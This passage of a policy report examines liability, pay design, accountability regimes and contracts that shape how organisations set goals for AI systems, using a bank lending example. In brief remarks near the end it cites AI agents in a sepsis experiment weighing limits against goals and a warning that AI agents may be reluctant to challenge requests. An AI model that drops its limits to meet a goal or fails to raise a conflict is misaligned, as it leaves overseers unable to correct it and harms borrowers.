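The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which came into force in December 2024, extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. Injured people do not have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, and the rules apply to products placed on the market after that date.

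This Directive is aimed at manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. It does not make a bank liable for only using a credit model, or an employee liable for setting the model's target, though a bank that substantially modifies the model may count as its manufacturer. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss, so a borrower with a ruined credit record could not use it even against the developer.

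A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped the borrower more by making it easier to sue whoever was at fault. It would have let courts presume some of what claimants normally have to prove. National law would still have decided whether a manager could be sued personally. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims against deployers for carelessness still depend on each country's law.

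The EU's AI Act regulates deployers directly. It classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank's clerk would therefore need both the skill to judge an offer and the power to reject it.

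These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A deployer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the bank example, the bank, as the deployer, would pay the fine, and the manager who set the target would not. The Act does not itself give borrowers a right to compensation.

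In the United States, liability for AI depends mainly on general law, which varies between states. Since January 2026, a California law, Assembly Bill 316, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, which could include an individual manager. But the injured person still needs grounds for a claim, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm.

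Anti-discrimination law can apply to both the deployer and the developer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated, but it exposed the developer to claims that people usually bring against employers. Federal courts have generally held, however, that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the same laws. In Massachusetts' settlement over discriminatory lending, it was likewise the company, Earnest, that agreed to pay.

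American employees remain liable for their own wrongful acts even when they commit them for their employer, so a borrower could in principle sue the bank manager for negligence. The borrower would have to show that the manager owed him a duty of care when she set a target for the whole bank, and courts are often reluctant to recognise such a duty for purely financial losses. The bank is also a more attractive defendant because it has more money. If the bank lost, it could cut the manager's bonus, dismiss her or do neither.

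## Changing pay, authority and instructions inside organisations

If a bank compensates its borrowers but doesn't change the manager's bonus or job, she still has the same reasons to choose an aggressive target. The bank can change those reasons by changing how it pays her. It can also change who chooses the target, or what that person has to put in writing.

### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Deferral means paying a bonus some years after the manager has earned it. A malus rule lets the bank cancel a deferred bonus if losses appear before the payment date, whereas a clawback lets it recover a bonus already paid.

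Like the threat of dismissal, the threat of losing pay deters the manager from choosing the aggressive goal only if the manager stands to lose more than 5. The careful goal earns the manager a bonus of 0.4 a year, so this amounts to over twelve years of bonuses.

Actual clawback periods are shorter than that. According to *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021), British banks could then claw back bonuses for seven to ten years. A manager who had always chosen the careful goal would have 2.8 at stake after seven years and 4 after ten, so she would still gain from switching to the aggressive one. A manager who started with the aggressive goal would earn 1 in every good year and have 5 at stake after five good years. She would have no reason to become careful until then, and there is a 41% chance that the loss comes sooner.

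The bank's shareholders can also undo a clawback by changing the rest of the contract. Suppose a clawback puts 6 at stake, enough to keep the manager on the careful goal. If the bank raises her share of the gains from 10% to 13%, the aggressive goal adds 0.65 a year to her bonus and costs her only 0.6 in expected clawbacks. Shareholders may want this outcome. In the model that Hoffmann and colleagues analyse, shareholders expect the government to rescue the bank, which lets them borrow cheaply for risky projects, so they reward bankers for taking too much risk. Deferring pay reliably reduces risk in this model only if the delay is moderate and the bankers have lucrative offers elsewhere. A long enough delay always increases risk. Hoffmann and colleagues would rather make shareholders put up more of their own money, which would give them a reason to write prudent contracts.

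One part of a contract can cancel the effect of another. In a laboratory experiment, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, asked people to invest for an imaginary bank and paid them real bonuses. Those who received a fixed proportion of any positive return took more risk than they had chosen for a hypothetical inheritance of their own. A cap on the bonus reduced the share of people choosing high-risk assets, as did a malus rule that cancelled the bonus if the project failed in the next period. When the bonus also depended on reaching a high target, all the groups took more risk and the differences between them were no longer significant. The same problem would arise in the bank example if the manager's bonus required a gain of 10. The careful goal would then earn her nothing, and she would choose it only if she had more than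 9 at stake.

Participants could do arithmetic to reveal more investment options. Another drawback of the cap was that nearly 20% of those with a capped bonus did no arithmetic, compared with 7% under the malus rule. In a related experiment with 253 people, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus worked less well when bonuses depended on beating colleagues. People took less risk when their bonus depended on the whole team avoiding a loss.

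Evidence from real banks on whether deferring pay reduces risk-taking is mixed. In 2010, China's banking regulator ordered banks to defer 40–50% of senior managers' variable pay for at least three years. *Deferred cash compensation and risk-taking* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined 14 listed banks and found that they took less risk afterwards, especially those that had taken the most. *Does inside debt alleviate banks' risk taking?* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2019) put the reduction at about 16%, but found it only at banks under strong government control. Official pressure may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of deferred pay. A simulation based on 85 American banks, in *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking* (Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan), implied that deferral made no material difference.

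British banks responded to a cap on bonuses by raising salaries. *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, reported that nobody had yet clearly identified the cap's effect on individual bankers' risk-taking. British regulators abolished the cap later that year, and in 2025 they shortened the time senior bankers must wait for deferred bonuses.

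American companies have more experience with clawbacks. In *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk*, Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023) found that companies with clawbacks had steadier share prices and invested and borrowed more conservatively, and that shareholders gained on average. In *Clawback adoptions, managerial compensation incentives, capital investment mix and efficiency*, Biddle, Chan and Joo (2023) studied 136 research-intensive companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks and found that their managers moved money from research to equipment. This made investment less efficient but protected profit-based bonuses, because research spending reduces reported profit at once, whereas companies spread the cost of equipment over years.

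These clawbacks also offer outsiders limited protection, because they usually recover only bonuses paid on profits that the company later had to correct in its accounts. A reckless approval target would not trigger one if the company reported its results accurately, however many borrowers the target ruined. Nearly all companies listed in the United States have had to adopt such a clawback since late 2023, but Biddle and colleagues cite an earlier argument that companies rarely enforced them. *Clawback provisions* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) reports that John Stumpf, the head of Wells Fargo, gave up more than $40 million in 2016 after staff under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts that customers never requested.

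### Executives who must answer by name

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in banking in 2016, makes senior executives answerable for specific parts of a firm. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve the appointment. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, regulators can fine or ban an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

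A manager could lose far more from a ban than from forfeiting a bonus. If she stood to lose 50, a ban would deter her from the aggressive goal as long as she expected it to follow more than one failure in ten. She might expect bans to be rarer than that. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* states that the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, had approved about 7,850 senior managers and received 16 reports of misconduct by senior managers in about four and a half years. The low figure could mean that the regime deters misconduct, or that firms seldom report it.

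About 95% of the 120 firms surveyed for the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) said the regime improved individual behaviour. But Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the sample covered less than a tenth of regulated firms, and firms have a reason to give their supervisor positive answers. According to DLA Piper, the Bank's evaluation also found side effects, including less diverse recruitment.

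The regime has no separate rules for AI. A parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior managers about harm caused by AI, Addleshaw Goddard reports. In October the authority published examples of good and poor practice, summarised in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that these examples did little to clarify what regulators expect. In November the authority reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their obligations when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Freshfields (2026) reports an official review's forecast that the regime will come under increasing pressure as AI systems start to act on their own.

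Part of that pressure comes from the difference between holding a title and having control. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to impose a choice, and real authority, the ability to do so in practice. An executive accountable for a lending system has formal authority over thousands of loans but can examine very few. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that organisations need to establish how many AI agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. A bank that names an executive without establishing this may only be deciding in advance who will take the blame.

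Personal responsibility can also lead executives to reject useful AI. Suppose loan officers make errors on 10% of loans and an AI system makes errors on 5%. The executive answers for every AI error but for only one in five of the officers' errors, because the officers take the blame for the rest. For every hundred loans, the executive therefore expects to answer for five errors with the AI and two with the officers. The executive will keep the officers, although twice as many borrowers will suffer from errors.

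### Final authority for a person or an AI

The bank must also decide whose judgement prevails when an officer and an AI system disagree. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this as a trade-off between making better decisions and keeping the employee motivated.

Suppose the bank is choosing terms for a business loan. Two sets of terms would work, and almost all others would lose money. The bank prefers one set, which is worth 100 to it, and the officer prefers the other, which is worth 80 to the bank. The officer values the bank's preferred terms half as much as her own. The harder she works to find out which terms are which, the more likely she is to succeed. The AI finds out with a fixed probability, its reliability, and then recommends the terms the bank prefers. If neither succeeds, the bank makes no loan.

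If the officer has final authority, she uses her own preferred terms whenever she finds them and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation. If the AI has final authority, her work matters only when the AI fails, so she works less. The table applies the paper's formulas to these invented values. It uses the paper's simplest assumption about the cost of effort, under which an officer with no AI always succeeds.

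| AI reliability | Officer's success rate if she decides | Value to the bank | Officer's success rate if the AI decides | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 25% | 88% | 73 | 75% | 70 |
| 50% | 75% | 73 | 50% | 70 |
| 75% | 63% | 78 | 25% | 80 |
| 100% | 50% | 90 | 0% | 100 |

An AI that is right half the time leaves this bank worse off than having no AI, because the bank loses more from the officer's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. If the bank uses an AI anyway, it should let the officer decide until the AI's reliability reaches about 67%. Above that, the AI should decide, because its better choices are worth more than the officer's lost effort.

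This trade-off can justify making the AI less reliable than it could be, as in the models of review described earlier. Athey and colleagues also conclude that a company may want an AI whose recommendations its employees dislike. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of a hiring manager who prefers candidates who look like him. An unbiased AI might push him to read every application, but he would be looking for arguments to hire the candidates he prefers. Letting the AI overrule him would reduce the bias but leave him with little reason to make an effort.

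The model measures success by value to the employer, so it does not directly measure effects on borrowers. It also implies that the employer should always give the AI final authority if the employee's preferences differ enough from its own. This might apply to a loan officer who insisted on terms that borrowers could afford, in which case the bank would have the strongest reason to take authority away from the person protecting borrowers.

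Companies may also stop paying for careful judgement. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes adequate work much easier and careful work only slightly easier. Suppose careful work always succeeds, careless work succeeds 80% of the time, and careful work takes 4 more units of effort, each equivalent to one unit of pay for the employee. Her pay for success must then be at least 4/0.2 = 20 to make care worthwhile. If AI reduces the effort of careless work by 4 units and of careful work by 1, the difference in effort grows to 7 and the necessary pay to 35. An employer may prefer to accept careless work and redesign the job so it involves little discretion or responsibility, though an officer in such a job might still formally have the final say.

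### Letting loss-bearers choose

People who could suffer from a decision sometimes have the power to stop it. Patients can refuse surgery, and loan contracts often forbid a company to borrow more without the lender's consent. A bank could give representatives of its borrowers and depositors a veto over lending targets, or a seat on the committee that sets them. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) proposes something similar for employees. Its measure of how a company divides decisions between people and machines includes workers' input into the limits of an AI system's tasks and their seats on the bodies that govern AI.

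A veto would stop the aggressive goal that loses 100, but it could also stop good ones. In the version where the goal loses only 20, it averages 7, which is better than a sure 4 for everyone taken together. A group that bears 90% of that loss will agree to the goal only if it receives more than 36% of the gain. Depositors on a fixed interest rate receive none of the gain, so they would refuse unless the bank offered them something in return. The choice of representatives also matters, because existing borrowers might block a target that would have helped applicants whom the bank now rejects.

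Giving representatives a seat but no veto is less likely to stop the bank from making decisions. They could explain what a default does to a family, which an approval rate does not show, but the other members could outvote them.

The bank could instead let whoever is accountable for the result, such as its head of risk, choose the goal. His pay would then matter as much as the manager's does now. If he gets no bonus for growth and would lose a job worth 3 to him after any failure, he will reject both versions of the aggressive goal. If he receives 10% of the gains but can still lose his job, he expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from either version and will accept both. He loses the same amount from dismissal whether the bank loses 20 or 100, so the threat of it gives him no reason to prefer the good version to the bad one. Replacing dismissal with a penalty of 10% of the loss would give him a reason,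 because he would then expect 0.7 from the good version and −0.1 from the bad one, compared with 0.4 from the careful goal.

### Putting the goal and its limits in writing

A bank could require whoever sets a goal to sign a record of the goal, the risk they accept and the people likely to bear the loss. For the 70 per cent target, the record would include a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, with nearly all of the loss falling on borrowers and depositors. Someone who has signed this cannot later say that she only asked for more loans. Relabelling a profit dial as a cheating dial made people more honest in the experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, which suggests that blunt wording can help. But the researchers chose that wording, and a manager writing her own record might be less blunt.

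A manager could understate the risk, and a few good years would not expose her. The bank could detect understatement by comparing many records. If managers sign off 100 goals, each with a stated 1% chance of failing, about one should fail if the estimates are accurate. Five or more failures would be very unlikely, provided the goals did not all depend on the same economy. The bank could then tie clawbacks to risks that managers left out of the record, so that a manager who disclosed a risk honestly would not lose her bonus through bad luck. That would protect good judgement, but it would also remove the penalty for a reckless goal that the bank had approved knowing the risk.

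Keeping records can also become a formality. An executive who must prove that she took reasonable steps has a reason to write whatever will look best in an investigation, and a manager who signs fifty records a year may copy the risk section from the last one. People would probably put more thought into a short record for the few goals that could cause serious losses than into a form for every instruction.

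Written limits can control the executor directly. Suppose the system scores 1 point for each approval and loses 5 for each default. It will approve anyone with less than a 20% chance of default, and if the manager doubles the points for approvals, that threshold rises to 40%. A rule against approving anyone with more than an 8% chance of default would still apply however she changed the points, as long as she could not change the rule herself.

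Such a limit depends on accurate information. If the system overstates applicants' incomes, their predicted chance of default falls and more of them pass, so the bank needs to verify incomes separately. Limits also have to be compatible with the goal, or the executor has to choose between the two, as the AI agents did in the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues. Requiring the system to stop and report such a conflict would return the choice to the person who signed the record. Without that requirement, the bank should not count on the system to object, because *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that AI agents may be reluctant to challenge a request. Limits also reduce the executor's discretion, and Korinek and Balwit note that delegation succeeds only if the executor has enough of it. For example, a fixed ceiling of 8% would turn away an applicant whose unusual circumstances made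 him a better risk than the model predicted.

### Paying AI suppliers by results

Many organisations buy their executor from another company, and the contract affects how well the executor works. Suppliers often charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* points out that this rewards a supplier for making the model think longer than necessary. The paper derives a contract that instead pays the supplier a share of the value of accurate output, to discourage it from secretly using cheap models.

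Suppose a customer has 100 tasks, each worth 1 if the answer is right. A cheap model can get at most 60 right and an expensive one at most 80. The supplier needs at least 4% of the value to make running the cheap model worthwhile, and at least 8% for the expensive one. The paper's formulas imply that the supplier will use the expensive model only if it receives at least 47% of the value. At 47%, the supplier gets 66 answers right and the customer keeps about 35. If the customer offers 20%, the supplier uses the cheap model and gets only 48 right, but the customer keeps 38.

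So the customer chooses the contract that leads to more errors. If she also had to pay outsiders 0.2 for each wrong answer, she would prefer the expensive model.

Results can also be hard to attribute. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, explain that a contract should put more weight on whichever measure contains less noise:

weight on results / weight on inputs = noise in the cost measure / noise in the results measure

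Noise in the results comes from both imprecise measurement and causes other than the supplier's work. Suppose the cost measure has noise of 4, while the results have noise of 12 from measurement and 4 from outside causes. Results should then get a quarter of the weight that the cost measure gets. Measuring results perfectly would remove the 12 and make the weights equal, but it could not raise the weight on results further. Loan repayments depend on jobs and interest rates as well as on the lending system, so a bank would usually do best with a mix of fixed and results-based fees.

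Tying the supplier's fee to a badly chosen result can give the supplier the same incentives as the manager. If the supplier receives 5% of the gain from lending and bears none of the losses, it earns 0.45 on average from the aggressive goal and only 0.2 from the careful one. Both companies would then profit from the goal that harms borrowers. A fee that depended on repayment over three years would suit borrowers better. But the supplier would then bear the risk of a recession, and might protect itself by rejecting applicants who would probably have repaid.

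### Designs tested with AI

Researchers have tried only some of these designs in teams that include AI. Holstein and colleagues paid human reviewers to think for themselves, and Srinivasan and colleagues appointed a safety lead in all-AI teams.

| Design | Main evidence | Was an AI system involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred pay and clawbacks | Banks, listed companies and laboratory experiments | No, borrowed from finance |
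| Named senior managers | British banking and insurance | Borrowed, and now being applied to AI |
| Final authority for a person or an AI | Economic model | In theory only |
| Veto or seat for loss-bearers | Practice in medicine and lending | Borrowed |
| Signed goal record | Experiments with relabelled goal dials | Yes, but they tested only the wording |
| Supplier paid by results | Economic models and simulations | Yes, with measured performance of language models |
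| Safety lead | Experiments with AI teams | Yes, but without human members |
| Bonus for independent review | Online experiment | Yes |

The evidence on pay should carry over fairly well, because replacing loan officers with an AI system doesn't change how a manager responds to her own bonus. The record of the Senior Managers regime is a weaker guide, because it comes mostly from a period when an executive could call in the officer who made a bad loan and ask why.
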